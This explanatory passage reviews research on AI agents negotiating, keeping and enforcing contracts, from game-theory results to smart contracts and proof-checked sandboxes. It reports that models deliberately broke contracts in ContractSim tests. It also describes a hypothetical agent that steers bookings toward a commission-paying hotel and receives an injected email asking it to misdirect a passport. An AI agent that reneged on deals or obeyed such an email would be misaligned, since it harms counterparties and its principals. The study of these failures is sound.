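A grower who values next season's deal at least half as much as this season's should therefore stay honest. The theorem assumes that both sides always find out about a breach and that there is no last deal. If both know that week twelve is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating that week. Since both will cheat in week twelve, staying honest in week eleven gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

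Software also allows a kind of agreement that people cannot make. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published the idea of a program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it acts. Take a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even in a game that they play only once. However, one extra space in either program would end the cooperation. The scheme also suits agents built on language models poorly, because much of their conduct depends on private instructions, and nobody can tell from a model's billions of numerical weights what it will do in week twelve.

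Sajja and colleagues prove a related result that requires only a visible plan. Suppose one agent can stick to a plan even when it would later gain by changing course, and the counterparty knows the plan before accepting the deal. If both would gain from keeping the deal, and the counterparty would rather have no deal than be cheated, the agent does best by planning to comply, because otherwise the counterparty will refuse. Sajja and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. If the agent plans to cheat only a little, the counterparty may still prefer the deal to nothing. For example, a retailer known to dispute one invoice in ten would probably still find growers willing to supply it.

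### Comparing the mechanisms

*CoopEval* tested several of these ideas on the same language models. Tewolde and colleagues used four games that reward selfishness:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- the traveller's dilemma, where two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5 dollars and the lower price takes most of the market, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge 2;
- a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns;
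- a public goods game, where three players can pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally, whoever paid in.

They added four kinds of mechanism to the games. Repetition gives the same players an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. With reputation, players change partners every round but can see how the new partner behaved before and, in a fuller version, how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Mediation lets a player hand its move to a mediator whose rules everybody knows. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on their actions. The agents wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts, and voted on which proposal to use.

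Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of mechanism can support full cooperation among rational players, given enough information about the past and a high enough chance of future rounds. Unlike Haupt's theorem, theirs does not rule out the bad equilibria, so everybody rejecting the contract and defecting is still a rational outcome. It was therefore unclear what real models would do.

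Six models played against each other: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each played every other and was told to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the score after a simulation in which users gradually move to the models that earn the most.

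| Mechanism | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the models defected almost all the time, except GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Contracts recovered about 80 per cent of the possible gain. Their lead over mediation barely exceeded the margin of error and came mainly from GPT-4o and the Qwen model, which often failed to delegate to the mediator when they should have. In the simulation, users abandoned models like these, and contracts' lead disappeared.

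Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at making the models cooperate. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, and more information about the past reduced cooperation further. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which people gave more when third parties rewarded their generosity than when the person they had helped did. If growers and retailers change partners often, reputation alone would not keep agents like these honest. This is also a bad sign for social norms, which outsiders enforce through disapproval.

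A high total score can be divided unevenly among the players. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, which is more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated, and the excess could only have come from other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. Contracts also confused the weaker models. In a separate game where players only had to coordinate on the better of two stable outcomes, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and the Qwen model to the better outcome.

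Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that the models gave for their moves. Most of the reasons included the model's own gain, at least in part, and almost none included conformity to a social norm. The instructions and the design, which gave the actions neutral labels and no story, made this result likely. Still, this means that the cooperation in *CoopEval* came from incentives that the experimenters enforced perfectly, so that no agent could sign a contract and then refuse to pay.

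### Negotiating a catering contract

Sajja and colleagues' test suite, ContractSim, removes that enforcement. It is closer to the crate contract than anything in *CoopEval* because it involves a supplier, a customer and a season of deliveries. In the negotiation stage, two agents agree on a contract in ordinary language. In the performance stage, an agent has to carry out a contract week by week and can break it at any time.

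The main version is about catering. A customer with 200 dollars wants pizza, pasta and soup every week, and a caterer buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes to make them. The contract runs for eleven weeks, alternating between six payment weeks and five production weeks, so the customer pays in the first week and the last. In the hardest settings, ingredient prices fluctuate, as little as half of an order may arrive, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil between production weeks. Only the caterer knows about these risks.

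Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing across six settings and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Assuming that both sides kept to them, 84.9 per cent of the contracts were good for both, and about one in seven left somebody worse off than no deal would have. When nothing was uncertain, some contracts were as good as any that full honesty could have produced. In the hardest setting, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that were good for both sides on average. A simple formula for making concessions, of the kind that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published in 1998, did better than the language models.

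Many contracts were also hard to keep. Sajja and colleagues calculated how likely a competent and honest caterer would be to meet all the terms. The average likelihood was 90.0 per cent, but only 77.4 per cent of contracts reached the researchers' standard of 95 per cent. Depending on the model, between 69.0 and 88.7 per cent of caterers' proposals were feasible, compared with at least 96.5 per cent of customers' proposals, which is odd because the caterer was the one who knew about the spoilage.

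The agents added contingency clauses, such as a right to make up a missed delivery the following week, only when Sajja and colleagues prompted them to. Even with the prompt, the contracts were hardly any easier to keep. Telling an agent to think about risk may therefore add a flood clause to the crate contract that isn't useful.

### Keeping the contract

For the performance stage, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 catering contracts themselves so that a model's poor negotiating would not affect the results. Each model played both roles. Its most important opponent was a simple program that kept to the contract until the model breached it, then stopped paying or delivering. The table shows how often the models broke a contract with this program without provocation, and how many of the breaches were deliberate rather than failures of planning or misreadings of the terms.

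| Model | Role | Games with an unprovoked breach | Deliberate breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Customer | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Customer | 44.4% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Customer | 27.2% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Caterer | 41.7% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Caterer | 28.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Caterer | 16.1% | 27.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until it had received all the food, then kept the last payment, which is a simple case of hold-up. It met its obligations in about 83 per cent of payment weeks, consistent with missing one payment in six. It ended up about 22 dollars better off than an honest customer, who finished with 344 dollars' worth of food and cash on average. In the crate deal without escrow, the same conduct would cost the grower the last 10,000 dollars.

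Caterers had different reasons for breaking agreements. One running on Claude Opus 5 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then decided it would lose less money by giving up those payments than by cooking. Gemini's breaches as a caterer were mostly planning failures, and it earned less than the honest program. The figures for deliberate breaches are the least certain in the table. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the breaches in a single pass by reading the agents' reasoning, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

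The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, and contingency clauses made no clear difference, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain the breaches. The models were not generally careless with money either. When Sajja and colleagues paired them with a program that never paid or never delivered, they stopped cooperating in at least 89.5 per cent of the games where they had the chance. As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to react and lost nearly 20 dollars on average before it stopped cooperating.

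These results come from agents instructed to maximise their own gain. Sajja and colleagues then added a sentence to the instructions and ran the games again. In one version, they told the agent to "avoid unilaterally violating the contract" and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. In another, they described repeated dealing and warned that "violating the contract may result in you losing out on future opportunities". With these additions, defection rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. Advice only to plan ahead and consider several outcomes had no significant effect.

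Honesty cost the agents money. With both additions, customers' earnings fell towards those of the honest program, and caterers' earnings fell well below them. No second contract ever followed, despite the sentence about repeated dealing. The agents became more honest because somebody had told them that their reputation was at stake. That is encouraging if the claim is true, but someone could easily exploit the agents by making it falsely.

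### Relying on an agent's word

ContractSim is a severe test because it had no court, penalty, rating or later deal, and the agents could not talk to each other once the contract had begun. A caterer facing ruinous ingredient prices could not ask for better terms, as a human caterer surely would. The instructions also described the exercise as a game, and agents might take a contract more seriously if they believed that real people would lose money. *Project Deal* cannot show whether they would, because Anthropic had guaranteed that the exchanges would go ahead. But ContractSim does test a bare promise, with t at zero, and most of the models defected, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts, often enough that a grower could not rely on their promises.

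Knowing which model the other side uses is of limited help in predicting whether it will keep a contract, because the same model can behave differently depending on its role and the setting. GPT-5.6 Sol broke nine contracts in ten as a customer and fewer than three in ten as a caterer, while Claude Opus 5 was more reliable as a customer. Sajja and colleagues also adapted the hardest catering setting to hotel cleaning, with sums 100 times as large, and to computing services, with sums 1,000 times as large, while keeping the rules the same. Averaged over both roles and all opponents, Claude Opus 5's rate of unprovoked breaches rose from 32.0 per cent in catering to 43.8 per cent in cleaning and 56.7 per cent in computing. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 58.0 per cent in catering to 70.2 per cent in computing, and Gemini's hardly changed. It is unclear whether the larger sums or the different trades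 caused the increases, but a model that is reliable in one trade may not be reliable in another.

Instructing agents to keep contracts is the easiest remedy, and it worked well. But the retailer controls its agent's instructions, the grower cannot read them, and the retailer earns more if it leaves out the sentence about keeping contracts. Sajja and colleagues conclude that agents will keep contracts reliably only if institutions give them and their principals a reason to. A grower can begin with the order of payments. If the other side's agent makes the last move, the money for that move should be put beyond that agent's control before the fruit leaves the farm.

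## Turning agreed terms into enforceable code

Escrow protects the grower only if the program holding the money contains the terms the two agents agreed on. The agents negotiate, a person or a model reduces their conversation to a list of terms, and someone turns the list into code. The code then pays out based on reports from the loading bay. The deal can change slightly at each step, and people may not notice until the money has moved.

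### From conversation to payout

Suppose the grower's agent offers a thousand crates every Tuesday at $10 each, with $500 off for each day a delivery is late and "some leeway" if the river road floods, and the retailer's agent agrees.

Computer scientists have a standard form for the next step, which Munindar Singh and his colleagues developed. It gives a commitment four parts: a debtor who owes something, a creditor to whom the debtor owes it, a condition that triggers the duty, and the duty itself. The crate deal contains at least two commitments:

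```
debtor:     retailer
creditor:   grower
condition:  1,000 crates arrive for the week
duty:       pay 10,000 dollars, less 500 for each day late

debtor:     grower
creditor:   retailer
condition:  120,000 dollars are in escrow
duty:       deliver 1,000 crates every Tuesday for 12 weeks
```

The simple crate program carries out only the first of these, since it has no penalty for crates that never arrive.

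The leeway for floods is also missing from the form, because "some leeway" doesn't specify how many days are allowed or who decides that the road has flooded. Whoever fills in the form has to drop the term, ask the two sides what they meant, or make up a number. If a model writes "three days", it has added a term that neither side agreed to.

Other ambiguities end up in the code. A delivery due on Tuesday that arrives the following Monday is six calendar days late but only four working days late. The penalty is 3,000 dollars if weekends count and 2,000 if they don't. Everyone in the trade may assume they don't, but a program that subtracts one date from the other will charge for six days.

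### Checking the translation

One safeguard is to show both principals the finished terms before they take effect, which works best if the principals can read them. Napoli, Romani and colleagues observe in *Light and Shadows of Smart Contract Development with LLMs* that writing smart contracts is still almost out of reach for people who are not expert developers. Few growers could therefore check the code themselves. They could check a list of terms in ordinary language, but they would have to trust that the code matches it.

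A consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. Asking the consumer to approve each choice would defeat the purpose of using an agent. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a compromise, an open standard that records the terms an agent accepted before a purchase and holds higher-risk choices until a person approves them.

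Another approach is to look for absurd outcomes that the terms would allow. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The paper proposes "formalizer agents", which would draft the formal terms, explain them in ordinary language and search for cases like this one to show the parties before they sign. For the crate contract, a formalizer might point out that delivering a thousand empty crates on time would satisfy the terms. The idea is promising but untested. It would also help with contingencies, which the agents in ContractSim included only when prompted.

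### When the report is wrong

A correct program can still pay the wrong amount if it receives incorrect information, even when nobody lies. The crate program's only evidence of a delivery is the oracle's report. If the scanner at the loading bay breaks down on Tuesday and starts working again on Thursday, a punctual delivery is dated Thursday and the grower loses 1,000 dollars. If the scanner records 1,000 crates and the retailer then sends back twenty that are crushed, the retailer has paid 200 dollars for fruit it doesn't have.

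A clerk could correct such a mistake after a phone call, but the program has no rule for returning the money unless the agents wrote one. They could have delayed each payment for two days so that either side could object, or required the carrier's record to match the scanner's. Either precaution would make the grower wait longer for payment, and somebody would still have to settle any objections.

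Sometimes the report is accurate but the two sides understand it differently. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a record of a hotel confirming a booking at a certain time remains true if the hotel later cancels, but a record that the booking is currently confirmed becomes false. "1,000 crates delivered" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that the crates passed the scanner or that the retailer inspected and kept them.

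Quality is harder to put into a program than quantity. The retailer wants good fruit, which no formula fully defines. The agents could specify a lorry temperature, a minimum sugar content and a maximum share of crates with visible mould, but some fruit would pass all three tests and still be unpleasant to eat. Their other option is to let someone judge the fruit.

### Prose, commitments and code

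Contracts differ in how much they leave for someone to interpret later. Agents can write their agreement in plain prose and have another language model interpret it as a judge when questions come up. If the agreement allows "some leeway" and there is a flood, the judge could apply that phrase much as a sensible person would, but neither side can be sure in advance how many days it will allow.

Structured commitments like Singh's leave less open to interpretation, and a computer can check them for missing or conflicting duties before anyone signs. Wyse and colleagues note that such methods have often needed human experts to translate agreements into formal logic. Language models could do much of this translation, but they might mistranslate some terms.

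In a contract made purely of code, the agreement is whatever the program does. Xu describes such a contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court system combined. This is attractive for a computing job, where a proof of completion settles any dispute. But if the contract for the crates has no flood clause, the parties have no other text to rely on and nobody to hear an appeal.

A Ricardian contract joins legal prose to code. Ian Grigg introduced it in 1996 as part of a payment system called Ricardo, and according to Unchained he wanted to tie legal prose to machine-readable data. In a Ricardian crate contract, the program would handle the weekly payments and a paragraph of prose would provide for reasonable relief after a flood. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025), a proposal for agents that trade intellectual property, similarly puts a "legal wrapper" around the code so that the parties have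 legal recourse where technical enforcement is not enough.

The two halves of a Ricardian contract can contradict each other. If the prose grants three days' grace and the program deducts 500 dollars from the first day, the contract needs a rule about which one prevails. Even if the prose prevails, the program has already taken the money, and the grower has to ask for it back.

### Testing the forms in a game

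Wyse and colleagues compared several of these forms in an experiment called CT-Bench, published in July 2026. Two agents each try to cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. One player, Red, has 14 red chips and the other, Blue, has 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the final square. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one who doesn't gets nothing. Both players can finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, neither can on another 20, and on the remaining 40 Red can finish alone but Blue needs help.

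In the main version, players can promise to spend their own chips on some of each other's later moves, but cannot swap chips directly. They can also break their promises, and a player who has already received help has little reason to return it, which is the hold-up problem again. The six models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models, all now superseded. Each played against copies of itself and was instructed to be selfish. Without contracts, they broke 32 per cent of their promises on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Haiku to 94 per cent for the smaller Qwen model.

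Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game, for up to eight turns. They tried three types:

- In the square-by-square contract, the players agreed who would pay for which squares. A judge model turned the conversation into structured terms, both players had to accept them, and the game then transferred the chips automatically. A player who could not supply a promised chip scored zero.
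- In the prose contract, the players negotiated over squares in the same way, but nobody wrote the terms up. The judge read the whole conversation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it.
- In the points contract, each player promised the other a share of the 20 points for finishing, and the game enforced the split.

In the table, joint reward is the two players' total score as a share of the highest possible total. The last column comes from a version where the players could swap chips on the spot.

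| Contract | Joint reward with promises | Both players finish | Joint reward with immediate swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0.81 |
| Prose, read by a judge | 0.75 | 57% | 0.73 |
| Points, enforced by code | 0.78 | 62% | 0.82 |
| Square by square, enforced by code | 0.89 | 79% | 0.84 |

The differences were largest on the boards where each player needed the other. Both players finished in 79 per cent of those games with the square-by-square contract, compared with 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with a prose contract.

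Three models account for nearly all of the improvement from 0.77 to 0.89. The smaller Qwen model went from 0.52 to 0.82, the larger one from 0.66 to 0.90, and GPT-4.1 from 0.72 to 0.88. Haiku and the two Llama models had done well without a contract and hardly changed. Enforcement helped much less when players could swap chips immediately, since they had no delay in which to break a promise, unlike the parties to a twelve-week supply deal.

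The benefit was clearest when Wyse and colleagues paired a fairly reliable model with an unreliable one, on boards where each needed the other. With GPT-4.1 playing first against the smaller Qwen model and no contract, GPT-4.1 scored nothing and Qwen averaged 8 points. With the square-by-square contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 54 and Qwen 47, so Qwen had also been lowering its own score by breaking its promises.

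### Why the prose contracts did badly

The judge seems to have caused few of the problems. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors in 1,155 moves that the judge approved under prose contracts, and each time it had confused one square with another nearby. That count excludes any moves the judge wrongly refused, so its full error rate could be higher.

The players' own behaviour explains more. In games where both players needed help, each had to get two chips from the other, but contracts of either type covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so they had to arrange the rest during the game. They proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game with a square-by-square contract and 1.4 with a prose one. When players with a prose contract declined to trade, they cited the contract in their reasoning 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for players with a square-by-square contract. Those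 with prose contracts apparently thought the conversation had covered more than it had.

This test puts prose at a disadvantage, because the "contract" was a raw transcript that included abandoned offers. A retailer and a grower who wanted a prose contract would normally write down only the terms they settled on. In *Use Your Words*, Schiavone required language-model agents to include certain essential elements in every contract, but left the contracts in natural language. The agents readily adopted the contracts and kept to them in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Much of the advantage in CT-Bench may therefore come from having a clear list of terms, whether or not a computer can execute it.

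A clear list of terms can still record a bad deal. In one sample negotiation, neither player could finish the board alone, but a GPT-4.1 agent insisted that it could by taking a longer route. The other agent, also GPT-4.1, accepted this and added a green chip worth 5 points to its offer. The two had corrected several mistakes about which squares needed which colours, and both then agreed to the list. Asking them to confirm the terms could not have caught the false claim, because both treated it as true.

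### Who gained from the contracts

On the boards where only Red could finish alone, the square-by-square contract raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to Red's. Blue was in the position of a grower with one possible buyer, so this looks encouraging for small suppliers, but Red did not use its stronger bargaining position. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models found it hard to work out a favourable set of squares and a new route at the same time, and so settled for balanced terms. Even on these unequal boards, 49 per cent of the square-by-square contracts gave each player the same number of squares.

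Points contracts removed that difficulty because the players only had to negotiate two numbers. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, the contract required only one player to give the other points. In one game, Red demanded all 20 of Blue's points for one red chip, and they settled on 18. Red took more when it understood its position better. When GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's chips and routes during negotiation, Red gained a net 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when they could not.

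A more capable model would probably have less trouble with the square-by-square version, so the gains for the weaker side may not last. Most of the models also played each board only once per contract type. CT-Bench was very orderly, with no events like a flood, and Wyse and colleagues caution that precise contracts may do worse where the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

### Agents that write their own smart contracts

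The agents in CT-Bench filled in a form designed by the researchers. Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa have worked on agents that write the contract's code themselves, with funding from ARIA, a British government research agency. In an interview for ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro says that agents that don't trust each other can devise useful contracts, write them in a programming language and deploy them on a blockchain. He came to the subject after finding that the easiest way to make agents communicate efficiently was to let them work out a method themselves. The team now wants to extend the work from two agents to tens, hundreds or a thousand, and from contracts to whole systems of rules for working together.

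In the interview, Marro describes negotiation between agents as "surprisingly feasible" and says they can now negotiate, implement and enforce an agreement. The interview contains no success rates or sample contract, so it is unclear how often the finished program did what both agents had meant.

In June 2026, ClawBank announced a more commercial effort, a deal for a logo. ClawBank supplies agents with companies, bank accounts and digital wallets. Its partner in the deal, Shodai, turns agreements into programs that track each milestone and carry out the next step. The companies described the deal as a Ricardian contract between two incorporated agents. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, told Unchained that this "was not a scripted demo" and that he had given the agents one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

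If the account is accurate, agents can choose something to trade, agree on terms and put them into both prose and code with existing commercial tools. Unchained gives neither the price nor a record of the transaction, so it's unclear whether the agents bargained well. Both also appear to have been ClawBank agents, so they may not have been strangers with opposed interests. The announcement mentions no problems, so the deal apparently didn't test whether the Ricardian contract's prose and code would lead to the same payment in a dispute, such as one over a logo the buyer disliked.

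### Deals that bind everyone or no one

The crate deal has had two parties so far. Now suppose the grower has no lorry and must hire a haulier. Growing and packing a crate costs the grower 6 dollars, hauling it costs the haulier 2, and the retailer values it at 12, so the three can gain a total of 4 dollars.

The grower signs with the retailer at 10 dollars, packs the fruit and then approaches the only haulier in the district, having already spent 6 dollars. A lorry costs the haulier 2 dollars but is worth 10 to the grower. If they split the 8-dollar difference evenly, the haulier charges 6, and the grower has spent 12 dollars to earn 10. Hiring the haulier first doesn't solve the problem, because the retailer can then press for a lower price from a grower who already owes money for a lorry.

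*Smart Contracting in Network Markets* (Duffie and Wang, 2026) shows how a smart contract can prevent this. Each pair of firms bargains separately, and a firm that likes the terms proposed to it gives them a "greenlight". The protocol turns all the proposed terms into binding contracts at once, but only after every firm has given its greenlight, so the grower is never committed to the retailer without also having a lorry.

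Duffie and Wang prove that under this protocol the firms immediately agree on efficient contracts, meaning those with the largest total gain. The result holds in every Perfect Bayesian equilibrium with Markov strategies. In such an equilibrium, each firm does the best it can given beliefs that fit what it has observed, and its choices depend only on the current state of the bargaining. In an earlier version (2025), they find that every firm gains equally in tree-shaped networks, which include chains like this one and hubs with several spokes. For the crates, each firm would gain a third of 4 dollars, or about 1.33. The retailer would pay 10.67 and the haulier would charge 3.33.

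The same protocol would suit a developer who needs several adjoining plots of land, because the last owner to sell could otherwise demand a very high price. Duffie and Wang also give the example of purchases that depend on a loan from a third party.

The proof assumes complete information, so everyone must know the retailer's 12-dollar limit and everybody else's costs. Agents seldom know this much about each other, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to them, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out. The greenlight protocol removes the risk of signing first, but a haulier that misjudges the grower's costs can still ask for too much and lose the deal for everyone.

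Carrying out a deal is a separate step from signing it. *DvP Atomic Settlement*, a technical guide, explains that on a single blockchain network, one transaction can complete both sides of an exchange or neither. Across separate networks, current methods still depend on trusted intermediaries, oracles or optimistic assumptions. Fruit is not on any network, so even if the three crate contracts became binding at the same instant, the grower would still have to pack the fruit before the lorry came.

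Richard Holden and Anup Malani had earlier proposed a different remedy in *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts*. A blockchain can make the original contract impossible to renegotiate, so a retailer couldn't reopen the price after the grower had packed the crates. But the two sides also couldn't reopen it after a flood, even if both wanted to.

### Proof before action

Penalties for breach apply only after the harm is done. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that compensation cannot undo every harm and that an agent may not care about penalties. Their Proof-Carrying Contracts, published in October 2026, are designed to block forbidden actions before they happen.

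In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent. The contract contains three clauses that must hold at every moment:

```
total commitments, including fees, are at most 2,000 euros
the passport goes only to the designated consulate
every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10
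```

The agency's agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a separate 300-euro escrow for the agency's fee. The agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use one of a few tools, such as one for booking a hotel. With each request it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the clauses. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, which is roughly this:

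```
for every current situation that fits what the agent can see,
and every situation the action could lead to:
    all the clauses hold
```

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros to one hotel and wants to book the other nights for up to 1,200. The total could reach 2,100 euros, so the statement is false and no valid proof of it exists. A booking capped at 1,100 euros would pass. The agent has to find the proof, which can be hard. Checking it is easy, so the Airlock needs only a small checking program.

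Ciliberto and colleagues describe a devious agent booking a hotel. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent gets the hotel rated and receives a score of 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded score. It then books the Hotel Aurora, which scores 8, for 900 euros. Later it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock cannot detect the commission or the trick in the email. It blocks the Belvedere booking and the passport transfer because no proof can show that they satisfy the clauses.

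The agent also tries to collect the fee early but fails because the visa is still pending. Once the bookings are confirmed and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove the job is complete, and the Airlock releases the 300 euros without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back. A grower would like this arrangement because a retailer could not delay payment by inventing a complaint.

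### What the proofs leave to trust

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the job, whatever the agent's intentions, and that the contract can end only in the ways agreed. They checked the proofs by computer in a language called Lean. The theorems assume that the proof checker and the Airlock's software work correctly, that the agent has no other way to act on what the contract protects, and that the descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do. If a booking service adds a fee that its description rules out, the family can go over budget even though every proof was valid.

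They name two conditions for connecting the Airlock's records to the real world. Fidelity requires the records to describe the world correctly, so a scanner that reports a punctual delivery as late violates it. Adequacy requires the clauses, when applied to correct records, to give the parties the protection they wanted. The thousand empty crates violate adequacy because the count is right but the retailer still has no fruit. A proof can establish adequacy only after someone has stated exactly what protection the parties want, and no proof can confirm that the statement matches their intentions.

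For each remaining assumption, Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record who is responsible for it, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. The carrier might be responsible for its tracking data and the retailer for its scanner. The parties then know whom to ask when a payment goes wrong, which they can't tell from the simple crate program.

Finding proofs may also take a lot of time and computation. If an agent can't find a proof in time, it can't act, even when the action is harmless. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often that would happen or how much computation the proofs would need. The Airlock also controls only what an agent does through its tools, so it could stop the retailer's agent from spending more than 12 dollars a crate but could not make anyone pick the fruit.

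When they sign, the parties appoint an expert to judge matters that no formula can capture, such as whether a hotel suits a family. In the travel contract, the expert is a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, which rates hotels from photographs and reviews. The contract treats its rating as true, so the proofs can use it like any other number. The proofs don't show that the rating is accurate, and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could write a hotel description to win a high score for a poor hotel. They advise the parties to test the expert on borderline and misleading cases, fix what evidence it receives and limit repeated requests for a better rating.

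The retailer and the grower could appoint an expert in the same way to rate photographs of each delivery, and the retailer would pay in full only if the score was 7 or more. That would give "good fruit" a definite meaning in the program. But growers and supermarkets may disagree about whether a slightly bruised peach is good, and the payment would depend on which model and prompt the two agents had chosen.

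## What it means for a contract to respect social norms

Social norms affect four parts of a deal: how the two sides may bargain, what they may agree to, how they fill gaps in the terms, and how they treat a breach. Growers and supermarkets could therefore accept the same expert's score for a bruised peach and still disagree about the contract.

Social norms apply first to bargaining. In many trades, it is acceptable for a grower's agent to claim to be in no hurry while the fruit ripens, because buyers expect some bluffing about patience. But if the agent invented a rival buyer, other traders would probably hold it against the grower, even if the retailer could easily afford the final price.

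Norms also limit what the two sides may agree to. Suppose one of the twelve Tuesdays is a harvest festival, when by custom nobody in the valley picks fruit. Both agents might accept the date because neither knows about the festival, or because the price makes it worth ignoring. Either way, the retailer and the grower would have agreed to have fruit picked that day without the pickers' consent.

The flood exposes a gap in the contract, because the two sides never decided what should happen if the road closed. If the grower carelessly sends only 990 crates, that is a breach. The grower is clearly at fault, and the question is how the retailer should respond. Most buyers would call and accept ten extra crates the following week, but the simple crate program would withhold the whole 10,000 dollars.

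An agent can respect norms in one of these places and violate them in another. For example, Therapist 2.0, the negotiating agent that built rapport to extract more value, could bargain politely for terms that growers would find shameful.

### The flood

Suppose the river road closes on the morning a delivery is due and reopens the following Monday. The fruit arrives six days late and the program deducts 3,000 dollars. The grower receives 7,000 dollars for crates that cost 8,000 to grow, pack and deliver. The retailer also loses money because its shelves are short of fruit for six days, and 500 dollars a day may be a fair estimate of that loss.

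Human traders in a long relationship would usually excuse the delay or renegotiate. The best-known evidence comes from Stewart Macaulay's interviews with businessmen, published in 1963. *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (Levy, 2017) recounts that they deliberately left much of their dealings vague and relied on reputation more than on courts. Macaulay wrote that insisting on detailed terms "indicates a lack of trust and blunts the demands of friendship". Levy cautions that firms probably negotiate contracts more carefully now that they have large legal departments, although later research also found that business relationships matter more than the paperwork. These findings don't show how often buyers excuse suppliers for delays caused by a flood.

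An excuse is also harder to program than it looks. Suppose a hill road stays open, and using it costs the grower an extra 1,000 dollars but gets the fruit there two days late instead of six. If each late day really costs the retailer 500 dollars, the detour saves the retailer 2,000 dollars and is worth taking. The table shows what the flood would cost the grower under three rules.

| Rule | Grower waits for the river road | Grower takes the hill road |
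|---|---|---|
| The program as written | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| No penalty while the river road is closed | 0 | 1,000 |
| No penalty if the grower does what is practicable, and the two sides split the extra haulage | 3,000 | 500 |

The program as written gives the grower a reason to take the hill road, but makes the grower pay for everything. With a simple flood clause, the grower saves 1,000 dollars by letting the fruit sit. The last rule is probably closest to what experienced traders expect of one another, but it depends on what is "practicable", which no road sensor can measure.

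### Norms as mutual expectations

A buyer who forgives a penalty might just be kind. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a more exact account of when such conduct reflects a norm in *The Rules We Live By*, a chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

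- They expect enough others to follow it.
- They believe that enough others expect them to follow it, and perhaps would punish them if they didn't.

In the flood example, a buyer must know that the trade gives regular suppliers a few days' grace, see other buyers giving it, and believe that people in the trade think buyers should give it. Brushing one's teeth fails this test because people do it regardless of what they expect of others.

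Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what a norm changes. The table ranks the outcomes from the retailer's point of view, with 1 as the best.

| Outcome | Self-interested retailer | Retailer who follows the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Both defect | 3 | 2 |
| Only the retailer defects | 1 | 3 |
| Only the grower defects | 4 | 4 |

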